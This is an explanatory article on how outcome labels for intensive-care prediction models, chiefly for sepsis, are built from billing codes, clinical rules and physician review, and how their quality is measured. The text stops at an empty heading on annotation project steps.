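# Rule-Based and Expert-Annotated Outcome Labels for Clinical Machine Learning in Intensive Care, and How Their Quality Is Validated

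## What an outcome label is and how it is judged

An outcome label records whether a past patient had a condition and, often, when it began. Models that predict medical events learn from these labels. In intensive care, the most studied condition is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Hospitals want early warning of sepsis because treatment works better the sooner it starts. Most labels come from a program that applies fixed criteria to electronic health records, while fewer come from physicians who judge each case. Both kinds contain errors, and much of the research in this field consists of measuring them.

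The models rely on supervised learning. A training program receives many past cases, each with measurements and a label, and adjusts the model until its output for each case is close to the label. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example. Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, took a sepsis model supplied by Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, and trained it on about 250,000 of its own patient encounters. The inputs included age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and drugs. The labels came from Sepsis-3, a 2016 consensus definition that a program can compute from the record. The trained model produced a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes for every adult in the hospital, including those in intensive care. The score ranks patients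 by risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis.

No step in this procedure checks the labels. Cheng, Shao and colleagues point out in *Accuracies of Training Labels and Machine Learning Models* that supervised learning usually assumes the labels are completely correct. If a septic patient is labelled negative, training pushes the model towards low scores for patients with similar measurements.

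### Recorded and constructed outcomes

For some outcomes, it is reasonable to assume the labels are correct. A hospital records the date and time of a death, and two people who look it up will find the same answer. Johnson, Ghassemi and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*, describe mortality as a relatively robust outcome, but add that researchers mostly use it as a stand-in for how ill the patients were.

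Somebody has to construct labels for sepsis, kidney injury, respiratory failure and delirium from other entries in the patient's record. Kidney injury shows up as a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, but researchers must choose how large a rise counts. Rhee, Jentzsch and colleagues chose a doubling in *Variation in identifying sepsis and organ dysfunction*. They also counted mechanical ventilation as a sign of organ dysfunction, which is sensible for failing lungs, but patients are also ventilated for operations.

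Delirium is even harder to label, because clinicians rarely write the word down, and a note that a patient was angry or yelling may describe delirium, dementia or ordinary anger. Cheng's team needed several weeks of meetings to agree on labels for 100 documents.

### Where constructed labels come from

Researchers take constructed labels from billing codes, clinical rules, the recorded actions of clinicians, and expert judgement.

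Billing codes are the easiest source of outcome labels to get. Hospital staff assign each stay a set of codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use to claim payment. Almost every patient has these codes, so a researcher can label millions of stays at little cost. But payment influences which codes staff assign, coding habits change over time, and two patients with the same illness may receive different codes, as Johnson and colleagues warn.

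Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, measured how often billing codes miss sepsis. Trained physicians reviewed the charts of 10,334 patients from ten German hospitals, and the researchers compared their findings with the billing data. Only 38.0% of the patients who met the Sepsis-3 criteria on chart review had a matching code, but 84.5% of the patients with a code did have sepsis. Although the physicians did not see the billing file, they could see any codes in the chart itself, which would tend to raise the agreement. Among cases of severe sepsis, the older term for sepsis with organ dysfunction, the share with a code ranged from 10.7% to 58.5% across the hospitals.

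Many cases of severe sepsis go uncoded because the treating clinicians never name sepsis in the chart. Thomas-Rüddel, Rose and colleagues (2025), in *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis*, re-examined the same data and found that clinicians had named it in only about half of the charts with severe sepsis. The code was assigned in 56.2% of those cases, compared with 5.5% of the cases where sepsis was not named. Schwarzkopf and colleagues suspect a financial reason for the remaining gap, since a sepsis diagnosis often brings a German hospital no extra payment. Patients with fewer failing organs, and patients whose infection was pneumonia, were less likely to have a code. Hospital mortality was 41.9% among coded patients, against 27.8% among all those with severe sepsis on chart review. A model trained on these codes therefore learns from patients who are sicker, and whose sepsis is more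 obvious, than patients with severe sepsis overall.

The problem also occurs outside Germany and in conditions other than sepsis. Rhee and colleagues compared billing claims with a clinical rule, without physician review of the cases, in 193 US hospitals. At the median hospital, the claims captured 30% of sepsis cases, 66% of acute kidney injuries and 66% of shock. Looser coding schemes recover some of the missing patients but also include patients without the condition. Schwarzkopf and colleagues tested one that counts any patient with both an infection code and an organ dysfunction code. It identified 72.7% of severe sepsis cases, but only 35.0% of the patients it identified had severe sepsis.

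Clinical rules assign labels directly from measurements, without a coder. Under Sepsis-3, a program typically checks for signs that staff suspected an infection, together with a rise of at least 2 points in SOFA, a score of organ dysfunction. The program can run on every patient in a database and gives the same result each time, whether or not anyone wrote "sepsis" in the record.

Clinicians' actions can also serve as labels, and they are most useful for dating a condition. An order for antibiotics or a blood culture has a time stamp and suggests that somebody was worried. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the first version of Epic's sepsis model took its cases from billing codes and its onset times from when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers who tested the model, objected that it had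 learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, whereas "we know that clinicians miss sepsis." A model can score well against such a label by raising an alert just as staff are about to give antibiotics. Many clinical rules partly share this problem because they use the same orders as evidence of a suspected infection.

Expert labels come from physicians who weigh the whole case, at the bedside or later from the chart. Unlike a simple rule, a physician can discount a low blood pressure that has an obvious other cause. Expert labels also cost the most and vary from one physician to the next.

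One project may use several of these sources. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Early Prediction* (2025) used ICD codes to identify septic patients and the first 2-point rise in SOFA to set the onset time for training. An expert physician confirmed the 121 septic patients in the test data. Because the physician confirmed patients who already had a code, any septic patient without one would have stayed in the test data labeled as non-septic.

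### Measuring labels against a reference

Researchers judge a set of labels by comparing it with a reference standard, a set of labels they treat as correct for the comparison. They count each kind of right and wrong label in a table called a confusion matrix. Schwarzkopf and colleagues report enough data on intensive care patients to calculate a confusion matrix for 1,000 typical stays, with chart review as the reference standard and the billing code as the label being tested.

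| | Sepsis on chart review | No sepsis on chart review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis code | 76 (true positives) | 9 (false positives) | 85 |
| No sepsis code | 109 (false negatives) | 806 (true negatives) | 915 |
| Total | 185 | 815 | 1,000 |

The usual measures are all fractions of this table.

- Prevalence is the share of all stays that are true cases: 185 of 1,000, or 18.5%.
- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that carry the mark: 76 of 185, or 41%.
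- Specificity is the share of non-cases that do not carry it: 806 of 815, or 99%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of marked stays that are true cases: 76 of 85, or 89%.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unmarked stays that are true non-cases: 806 of 915, or 88%.

Simple accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is not on the list because it can be high even for a label that identifies no sepsis cases. The codes are right for 882 stays in 1,000, but labeling every patient "no sepsis" would be right for 815.

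Predictive values also depend heavily on prevalence. Suppose the codes kept the same sensitivity and specificity in a population where 2.9% of patients had sepsis, the figure for all admissions in the German study. Among 1,000 patients, they would mark 12 of the 29 true cases and about 11 of the 971 others, so the PPV would fall from 89% to just over half. The actual PPV across all admissions was 84.5%, because false codes were even rarer outside intensive care. Still, a PPV measured in one ward is a poor guide to the PPV in another unless the prevalence in both is known.

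A prediction model produces a score, and a hospital has to choose the threshold at which that score triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms, so each threshold has its own confusion matrix. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of non-cases that trigger a false alarm, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen case has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

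As Dutta and colleagues note, AUROC does not depend on how common the condition is, so it is useful for comparing hospitals but a poor guide to how many alarms will be correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's model in four US health systems, setting the threshold in each so that the model caught 60% of cases. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC, 0.92, but only 20% of patients with an alarm had sepsis (the positive predictive value, or PPV). Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUROC, 0.85, but a higher PPV, 26%, because 6.4% of its encounters involved sepsis, compared with 1.8% at MetroHealth.

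AUROC depends on the labels. Epic had reported 0.76–0.83 for its first model. The University of Michigan team got 0.63 after using a definition of sepsis closer to the one US health agencies apply and dropping scores that came after a clinician had already intervened. They also used their own patients, so the comparison cannot show how much of the fall is due to the label alone. Changing the timing does not always have a large effect. When Wong and colleagues moved the event from the moment a patient met Sepsis-3 to the earliest order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the second model's AUROC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

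### Measuring agreement between physicians

Sensitivity and specificity need a reference. When two physicians label the same stays, neither has a better claim to be right, and the natural question is how often they agree. Raw agreement is misleading for rare conditions, since two people who say "no" to nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever they know. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

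kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two physicians review the same 100 stays and each marks 10 as septic, with 5 stays in common, they agree on 5 positives and 85 negatives, so the observed agreement is 90%. If each had marked 10 stays at random, both would mark a given stay as septic with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The low kappa is consistent with the physicians agreeing on only 5 of the 15 stays that at least one of them marked as septic. Fleiss's kappa is a similar measure for more than two raters.

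In the billing table above, the codes and chart reviewers agree on 88% of stays, and the same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.51.

Schwarzkopf and colleagues measured agreement between their reviewers with Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa and gives higher values when the condition is rare. They reported 0.87 for Sepsis-3. The two physicians in the example, with their kappa of 0.44, would have an AC1 of 0.88. Both numbers are correct, but an AC1 from one study should not be compared with a kappa from another.

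### No test settles the diagnosis

All these measures would be easier to interpret if a laboratory test could establish the correct label, as one can for a few conditions. *Toward an operative diagnosis in sepsis* (2008) describes the ideal as a test with perfect sensitivity and specificity, and notes that medicine rarely has one. *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* (2022) reports that sepsis still lacks a gold standard test. Current guidance, as summarised by Cisteró, Ceccato and colleagues (2026) in *Point-of-care LPS-induced TNF-α release testing for early sepsis risk stratification*, treats sepsis as a clinical diagnosis that no single test should establish or exclude.

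New blood tests for sepsis do not remove the need to choose a reference standard, because their developers have to validate them against one. Cisteró and colleagues assessed their test in 180 emergency patients. The same test was 70.6% accurate against Sepsis-3 and 77.0% accurate against a broader standard that also accepted patients who met an older definition of sepsis.

Every reference standard for sepsis is therefore a judgement, whether a committee made it once and wrote it into a rule or a physician makes it case by case. The usual substitute for a test is a panel of physicians. In *Physician agreement on the diagnosis of sepsis in the intensive care unit* (2019), three outside physicians supplied the "gold standard" using standardised case forms, without seeing the full medical records. *Ruling In and Ruling Out Sepsis Using Likelihood Ratios* (Navalkar, Wani and colleagues, 2026)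 used a similar panel to evaluate a blood test that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared as an aid to diagnosing sepsis. Some of the researchers work for the test's maker. In the main group of 419 patients, at least two of the three panellists had to agree, and the result was indeterminate for 41 patients (9.8%). A further reviewer then had to choose between sepsis and no sepsis for each of them, and in the analysis of the full group those 41 answers carry the same weight as the ones on which the panel had agreed.

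## How clinical rules turn patient records into labels

The 2026 review *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* found that 32 of 34 prediction studies used Sepsis-3 to label patients. Yet the share of patients with sepsis ranged from 0.15% to 50% across the reviewed studies. Some of this variation comes from differences between wards and hospitals, and some comes from programmers making different choices about details that Sepsis-3 leaves open.

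### The Sepsis-3 rule, step by step

*The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defined sepsis as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection." A program cannot apply this definition directly to patient records. The 19 specialists on the task force acknowledged that no clinical measure captures a dysregulated response, and they did not try to redefine infection. For practical use, they identified sepsis by a suspected infection plus a rise in SOFA score.

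Seymour, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*, turned this into a procedure for electronic records and tested it on 1.3 million encounters at 12 Pennsylvania hospitals. The procedure has four steps.

1. Find an antibiotic order and a body-fluid culture (of blood, urine or spinal fluid, for example) close together in time. If the antibiotic came first, staff must have taken the culture within 24 hours. If the culture came first, the antibiotic must follow within 72 hours. The pair stands in for a clinician's suspicion of infection.
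2. Set the time of suspected infection at whichever of the two events came first. This stands in for the start of the infection, although it really marks the moment when somebody acted.
3. Open a window from 48 hours before that time to 24 hours after it. The definition requires that the infection caused the organ dysfunction. A program can only check that the two happened close together.
4. Calculate SOFA through the window and look for a rise of 2 or more. The rise stands in for the life-threatening, dysregulated response.

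SOFA gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems, based on the oxygen level in arterial blood relative to the oxygen the patient breathes, the platelet count, bilirubin, blood pressure (or the dose of drugs that raise it), the Glasgow Coma Scale for consciousness, and creatinine or urine output. Two mild abnormalities are enough to raise the score by 2, since a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL and a platelet count of 140,000 per microlitre each add one point.

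Antibiotic treatment combined with a culture is an imperfect sign of infection. Surgeons, for instance, also give antibiotics to prevent infections. In *Robustness of sepsis-3 criteria in critically ill patients*, Verboom, Frencken and colleagues (2019) followed patients whose doctors had started antibiotics for a suspected infection in two Dutch intensive care units. On later review, they judged that 10% of the patients treated at admission had had no infection. The figure was 33% among patients treated for an infection that seemed to begin during their stay.

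In intensive care, the SOFA step removes few patients with a suspected infection. Seymour and colleagues found that 91% of these patients had a SOFA score of 2 or more, and Verboom and colleagues found that 90% of those with a suspected infection at admission met the full Sepsis-3 rule. In the data behind *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023), a patient with a suspected or verified infection had a 98% chance of a positive label. A Sepsis-3 label in intensive care therefore depends mostly on whether clinicians ordered an antibiotic and a culture. The SOFA step excludes many more patients on ordinary wards, since 41% of the patients with a suspected infection outside intensive care in Seymour's data had no SOFA points.

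### One patient with two onset times

Suppose a nurse draws a blood culture from a patient at 08:00 on Tuesday and a doctor orders an antibiotic at 11:00. At 20:00 the patient's mean arterial pressure falls below 70 mm Hg and a new creatinine result is 1.4 mg/dL, so SOFA rises from 0 to 2. The antibiotic followed the culture by three hours, within the 72-hour limit, so the time of suspected infection is 08:00 on Tuesday. The window for the SOFA rise runs from 08:00 on Sunday to 08:00 on Wednesday. The rise falls inside it, so the patient has sepsis under Sepsis-3.

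The Sepsis-3 definition does not specify when sepsis begins. *Prediction of Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit* sets onset at the first hour in which the SOFA score is 2 points above its value at the start of the window, which is 20:00 for this patient. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* uses the time of suspected infection, 08:00. *Applying artificial neural network for early detection of sepsis* uses the earlier of those two times, also 08:00, while *FedSepsis* uses the time when the patient has met both criteria, 20:00. All four papers use Sepsis-3 labels, but their onset times for this patient differ by up to 12 hours.

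A model's alarm at 14:00 would come six hours before onset by one label and six hours after it by the other. The choice of label also determines which data a model can learn from, because researchers usually train on data from before onset. If onset is at 20:00, those data include the culture and the antibiotic, so a model that receives orders among its inputs can learn to recognise patients whom doctors are already treating. An 08:00 onset prevents this because the orders come later.

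Programmers also vary the other steps. *Applying artificial neural network for early detection of sepsis* closes the window 12 hours after suspected infection instead of 24. The invented patient's window would then close at exactly 20:00, so a SOFA rise at 21:00 would come too late and the patient would be a non-case. The same paper counts an antibiotic only if the patient received it for at least 72 hours in a row, which excludes a patient whose doctors stopped the drug on the second day. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* replaces SOFA outside intensive care with qSOFA, a three-item bedside score of breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state.

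### How the choice of onset changes a model's score

Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, measured how much the choice of onset definition matters. They used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They excluded patients who had received antibiotics before intensive care, patients whose sepsis began within four hours of arrival, and patients in the cardiothoracic surgical unit, whose organ support would produce false labels. This left between 867 and 2,178 admissions with sepsis, depending on the definition.

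The researchers trained three types of model on each version of the labels: LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees; a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is a neural network for sequences; and a Cox model, which comes from survival statistics. Each model gave an hourly score for the risk of sepsis in the next six hours. The table shows the AUROC on patients not used in training.

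| Onset set at | LightGBM | LSTM | Cox model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA rise | 0.832 | 0.805 | 0.799 |
| Suspected infection | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Earlier of the two | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 |

LightGBM had the highest AUROC under every definition, and the Cox model had the lowest. But the Cox model scored 0.844 with onset at suspected infection, higher than LightGBM's 0.829 with onset at the earlier time. A reader who found those two numbers in separate papers would wrongly conclude that the Cox model was better.

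Much of the performance gap between definitions came from which patients were included rather than how onset was timed. Defining onset as the earlier of two times places it within four hours of arrival for more patients, and the study had excluded such patients. Cohen and colleagues therefore retrained the models with the same strict exclusions for all three definitions. The advantage of defining onset by suspected infection rather than by the earlier time shrank from 0.063 to 0.012 for the LSTM and from 0.064 to 0.015 for the Cox model. For LightGBM it fell less, from 0.040 to 0.022. Sepsis that appears soon after admission seems to be easier to predict, and a definition that keeps more of those patients produces higher scores.

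Changing the length of the SOFA window barely changed the models' scores, although it greatly changed the number of patients labeled septic. Accepting cultures other than blood as evidence of suspected infection lowered the AUROC of every model under every definition. The study covers one hospital, and its test sets held only 140 to 317 admissions, so the exact differences in scores may not carry over to other data. Although the models scored high with the suspected infection definition, the researchers considered the SOFA rise the most clinically meaningful onset because it marks when the organs begin to fail.

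### Kidney injury and the unknown baseline

The usual rule for acute kidney injury comes from Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes (KDIGO), an international body that writes guidelines for kidney care. Its 2012 guideline says that a patient has acute kidney injury after any one of these changes:

- creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours;
- creatinine reaches at least 1.5 times its baseline, in a rise known or presumed to have happened within the past seven days;
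- urine output stays below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per hour for six hours.

A program then grades the injury. Creatinine at 1.5 to 1.9 times baseline is stage 1, 2.0 to 2.9 times is stage 2, and three times or more is stage 3. Patients are also stage 3 if they meet the rule and their creatinine reaches 4.0 mg/dL, or if they start dialysis. The stage also rises as urine output falls further and stays low for longer. Rhee and colleagues used a doubling of creatinine, which corresponds to stage 2, so their rule left out the mildest cases.

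This rule is simpler to calculate than the one for sepsis, and it needs no evidence of what a clinician suspected. However, many patients arrive without an earlier blood test in the hospital's records, so the program has no baseline from which to calculate the threshold of 1.5 times baseline.

The guideline's suggestion, for patients with no sign of chronic kidney disease, is to assume a filtration rate of 75 mL per minute per 1.73 m² of body surface and to work backwards to the creatinine that such kidneys would produce. For men, the equation usually chosen for this (known as MDRD) is

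filtration rate = 175 × creatinine^−1.154 × age^−0.203

With a filtration rate of 75 and an age of 65, the creatinine comes out at about 1.0 mg/dL.

A 65-year-old man with chronic kidney damage may have had a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL for years. If he arrives with that value at a hospital that has no record of his earlier ones, a rule that assumes a baseline of 1.0 labels him with stage 1 kidney injury, though his kidneys haven't changed. Using the admission value as the baseline labels him correctly, but it misses a patient whose normal creatinine is 1.0 and whose kidneys failed at home, because his admission value is already abnormal. Some researchers instead use the lowest value of the whole stay, which identifies the second patient's injury if he recovers. However, muscles produce creatinine, and patients lose muscle during a long illness, so their lowest value may be well below their healthy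 one. An ordinary creatinine can then be mislabeled as an injury.

Intensive care nurses chart urine output every hour from a catheter bag, but ward staff often do not measure it. Two patients with the same kidney function can therefore get different labels because only one has a catheter.

### Lung failure and the chest image

Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is a sudden failure of the lungs in which fluid leaks into the air sacs. The 2012 Berlin definition has four criteria. The breathing failure must begin within a week of a known cause, such as pneumonia, or of new or worsening symptoms. A chest X-ray or CT scan must show opacities in both lungs that fluid around the lungs, lung collapse or nodules do not fully explain. Heart failure or fluid overload must not fully explain the breathing failure. The ratio of arterial oxygen pressure to the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled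 gas must be 300 mm Hg or lower while a ventilator or mask keeps the airway pressure at 5 cm of water or higher.

A program can compute the oxygen ratio directly. A patient who breathes 60% oxygen and has an arterial oxygen pressure of 90 mm Hg has a ratio of 90 / 0.6 = 150. The definition grades ratios above 200 as mild, above 100 and up to 200 as moderate, and 100 or lower as severe, so this patient would have moderate ARDS.

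The image and heart criteria for ARDS require a person to look at the image and decide whether the shadows are in both lungs and what caused them. Researchers who want an automatic label can search radiologists' reports for phrases such as "bilateral infiltrates," but the radiologist may have written the report without ARDS in mind. They can also drop the image from the rule, but the label then covers low oxygen from any cause, including pneumonia in a single lung. ARDS labels therefore depend on expert reading more than sepsis or kidney labels do. In 2023, specialists proposed a broader global definition that relaxes the equipment requirements by also accepting lung ultrasound and pulse oximeter readings, though a person still has to interpret the image.

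A program can take the time of an intubation or the start of a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) directly from the charted event.

### Missing values, old values and selective testing

Every rule depends on measurements that may not have been taken. In Seymour's data from outside intensive care, the arterial oxygen ratio was missing for 74% of patients with a suspected infection, bilirubin for 62% and the platelet count for 15%. The researchers replaced each missing value with a normal one, which they justified as standard practice for clinical scores and as the way a clinician would use the score at the bedside. A normal value is a reasonable guess when a doctor saw no reason to order the test. But when the score is used to make labels, a patient whose failing liver went untested gets the same zero for liver function as a patient with a healthy liver.

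Carrying old values forward causes a different error. Cohen and colleagues filled each gap with the patient's last measurement, which is common practice because SOFA needs a value for every hour. They note that hospitals typically run SOFA's laboratory tests only once a day, while monitors can track some of its other components continuously. If a patient's platelets start to fall just after the morning blood draw, the score does not reflect the drop until the next morning. An onset time that depends on a laboratory result can therefore be most of a day late, and will tend to fall at the hour when the hospital draws blood.

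Like kidney injury labels, labels based on a rise in SOFA score need a baseline. Singer and colleagues allow a baseline of zero for patients with no known organ dysfunction, and researchers set the baseline in several ways.

- *The influence of gender on the epidemiology of and outcome from sepsis* assumes zero for every patient before intensive care.
- *Correlation of clinical sepsis definitions with microbiological characteristics* uses each patient's best values from the previous three months, and zero where there are none.
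- Verboom and colleagues reconstructed the baseline from earlier hospital records and assigned 3 kidney points to patients with chronic kidney failure.

The choice of baseline matters most for patients who were already ill. A patient on long-term dialysis with a creatinine of 5.5 mg/dL scores 4 kidney points every day. If the baseline is set to zero, the rule labels that patient as having sepsis whenever a doctor orders a culture and an antibiotic.

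Verboom and colleagues tested how much such details change the results. Among the 501 patients with an infection acquired in intensive care, 52% met the rule when it required a SOFA rise of 2 within a four-day window. When the rule accepted any SOFA score of 2 or more, without a rise, 99% met it. When the rise had to occur between the day before the infection and the day of infection, 22% did. For infections present at admission, the share ranged from 68% to 96%. Patients who develop an infection in intensive care usually have failing organs already, so the share who meet the rule depends heavily on whether the program looks for a high score or a change in score. Mortality gave little help in choosing a version, since among patients labelled at admission it was 27% or 28% under every version.

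Selective testing distorts labels, and no method of filling gaps can repair the distortion. Clinicians order tests for patients who worry them, so the presence of a result is itself informative. Under Sepsis-3, septic shock requires both drugs to maintain blood pressure and a blood lactate above 2 mmol/L. In a Dutch study of infections acquired in intensive care, doctors measured lactate at the onset of infection in fewer than half of the patients. Of all the patients, 18% met the full rule for shock, and 28% met it once the researchers waived the lactate requirement for anyone without a measurement. Hospitals also differ in how often they test. Seymour and colleagues found a lactate result for 57% of patients with a suspected infection in the Kaiser Permanente hospitals of northern California, where a quality programme promoted the test, and for fewer than 10% in their other data. A rule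 that uses lactate would label shock more often in the California hospitals even if the patients were equally ill.

### Several definitions on the same records

*Comparison of Sepsis Definitions as Automated Criteria* (2021) compared Sepsis-3 and three other definitions with each other and with the billing code, using 286,759 stays of adult, nonsurgical patients at a hospital in St. Louis. Applying them all to the same patients removed differences between hospitals from the comparison. Sepsis-1, from 1991, requires an infection and two of four signs of inflammation (abnormal temperature, heart rate, breathing rate or white cell count). SEP-1 is the measure Medicare uses to grade hospitals on their care of severe sepsis. The Adult Sepsis Event is a rule the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wrote for counting cases from electronic records.

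| Definition | Share of stays | Hours from admission to onset | Share with a sepsis billing code | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-1 | 11.3% | 2.9 | 37.4% | 13.6% |
| Sepsis-3 | 7.5% | 4.1 | 40.1% | 18.8% |
| Billing code | 7.2% | none | all | 20.4% |
| SEP-1 | 4.8% | 7.6 | 48.5% | 22.5% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 4.4% | 4.6 | 54.5% | 24.1% |

Narrower definitions select sicker patients, but some of those patients do not meet the wider definitions. Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event are both meant to identify infection with organ dysfunction. Sepsis-3 marked 21,550 stays and the Adult Sepsis Event marked 12,494, with 7,763 in common. Only 36% of the Sepsis-3 cases were also Adult Sepsis Events, and 38% of the Adult Sepsis Events were not Sepsis-3 cases.

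Definitions that give similar totals can disagree even more about which patients have sepsis. Besides Sepsis-3, Verboom and colleagues recorded sepsis by the older criteria of 1991 and 2001, with trained researchers attending daily rounds. Among infections acquired in intensive care, 54% of patients met the older criteria and 52% met Sepsis-3, but the two methods agreed on 58% of patients. Chance alone would give about 50% agreement, so kappa works out at roughly 0.16. For infections at admission, where the methods agreed on 64% of patients, it is about 0.14. An epidemiologist counting cases in the first group would see little difference between the definitions, but the labels used to train a model would differ for 42% of patients.

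The choice of label definition has no consistent effect on measured performance. In *A comparative analysis of sepsis digital phenotyping methods* (2021), which covers more than 22,000 intensive care patients from a later version of the Boston database, two of three algorithms did better with Sepsis-3 labels than with billing codes. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a 2026 review, pooled many studies and found higher AUROCs with billing codes. The review attributes this to codes corresponding to sepsis that clinicians later confirmed, which is easier to predict than the early physiological change that Sepsis-3 is meant to catch. Dutta and colleagues' deployed model scored better against SEP-1 and Sepsis-3 than against the Adult Sepsis Event. None of these results shows which labels are more accurate.

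### SOFA-2 and the rules in use in 2026

SOFA dates from 1996, and intensive care has changed since then. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, October 2025) revised the score. Experts proposed the changes through rounds of structured voting, and the researchers then fitted and tested the score on 3.34 million patient encounters from nine countries. SOFA-2 keeps the six organ systems but adds modern treatments and changes the thresholds. Its AUROC for death in intensive care was 0.79, compared with 0.77 for the original.

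Some of the changes fix the weaknesses described above. According to the 2026 commentary *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress*, a pulse oximeter reading may now replace a missing arterial blood sample, a missing Glasgow Coma Scale score counts as normal, and patients on chronic dialysis receive a fixed kidney score. These rules should reduce differences in how programmers calculate the score, but they do not supply a patient's true baseline.

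Sepsis-3 labels change when the SOFA score changes, even when the wording of Sepsis-3 doesn't. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, applied Sepsis-3 with the old SOFA and with SOFA-2 to 74,615 intensive care patients with a suspected infection, from American and Dutch databases. The labels matched for 89.6% of patients (kappa about 0.79). SOFA-2 added the sepsis label to 6.8% of patients and removed it from 3.5%. Most of the additions came from the lung and kidney parts of the score. SOFA-2 allows pulse oximeter readings, gives points for high-flow oxygen and mask ventilation, and measures urine output per kilogram of body weight, which catches kidney trouble in heavier patients. Some patients lost the label because low doses of norepinephrine, a vasopressor, now score 2 points instead of 3.

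Onset times changed more than the labels did. Among patients with sepsis under both scores, the onset hour was the same for 61%, while SOFA-2 put onset earlier in 23% and later in 16%. The shift towards earlier onset appeared in the American databases but not in the Amsterdam one, so a hospital cannot assume the same shift in its own patients.

Deaths in intensive care do not show which score is right about the patients they classify differently. Among patients whom only SOFA-2 marked, 9.2% died, compared with 8.3% of those whom only the old score marked. Both rates lie between the 6.7% for patients neither score marked and the 15.6% for patients both marked.

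In the same study, only 49% of patients met Sepsis-3 with the old score, compared with around 90% in the Pennsylvania and Dutch studies. Zhu and colleagues used the patient's lowest SOFA score so far in the window as the baseline and calculated the change from it, whereas the Pennsylvania figure counts any score of 2 or more. This difference in method may not explain the whole gap, because the patients also differed.

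No new definition of sepsis has replaced Sepsis-3. The European and American intensive care societies published a consensus in March 2026, *Clinical criteria for the definition of refractory septic shock* (Leone, Myatra and colleagues, 2026), but it covers only the most severe form of the disease. *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score*, a single-hospital study, found excellent agreement between SOFA-2 and the current Sepsis-3 standard and called SOFA-2 a promising candidate for future definitions. Zhu and colleagues recommend using both scores until experts have validated updated criteria. Until then, the Sepsis-3 labels in two datasets can differ for about one patient in ten, and a researcher who wants to combine the datasets has to recompute one set of labels from the original measurements.

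## How physicians label intensive care data, and why this is hard to do at scale

Expert labels are expensive because a physician has to judge every case. They are worth the expense only if the physician adds judgement that a rule cannot, which depends on what the physician can see and how the project asks the question.

### At the bedside or from the record

The treating physician can record a judgement while the patient is still in intensive care, as physicians in Mannheim, Germany, did with a questionnaire about sepsis. Otherwise, a reviewer reads the patient's medical record after the patient has left.

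The bedside physician has examined the patient, seen whether the skin is mottled and whether the patient is more confused than yesterday, and heard what the nurse thinks. Much of this never reaches the record. The physician also knows whether they ordered a blood culture out of real worry or as routine, while the order looks the same in the database either way. But they have to judge before the culture result comes back and before anyone can tell whether the antibiotics are working. A physician who has already started treating sepsis also has a reason to answer that the patient has it.

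The reviewer knows the culture results and how the stay ended. If the cultures stayed negative and the blood pressure recovered after a change of heart medication, the reviewer can conclude that a heart problem caused the low blood pressure. But a reviewer who knows that a patient died of septic shock on Thursday may be misled into reading Monday's slight fever as its start, though nobody could have known that on Monday. The reviewer also has only what staff wrote down, so if no note mentions the skin, it may have been normal or nobody may have described it.

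Hindsight is partly an advantage when labelling data for an early-warning model, because bedside labels, like labels based on clinicians' orders, leave out cases that clinicians missed. Bedside labelling also works only on new patients, at the rate they arrive and while staff are busy. A researcher with a ten-year-old database therefore has to use reviewers. Some projects combine the two approaches, as Verboom's did by having trained researchers attend daily rounds in the Dutch units. A project can also hide everything in the record after a chosen hour, so that the reviewer judges without knowing the outcome.

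### The steps of an annotation project

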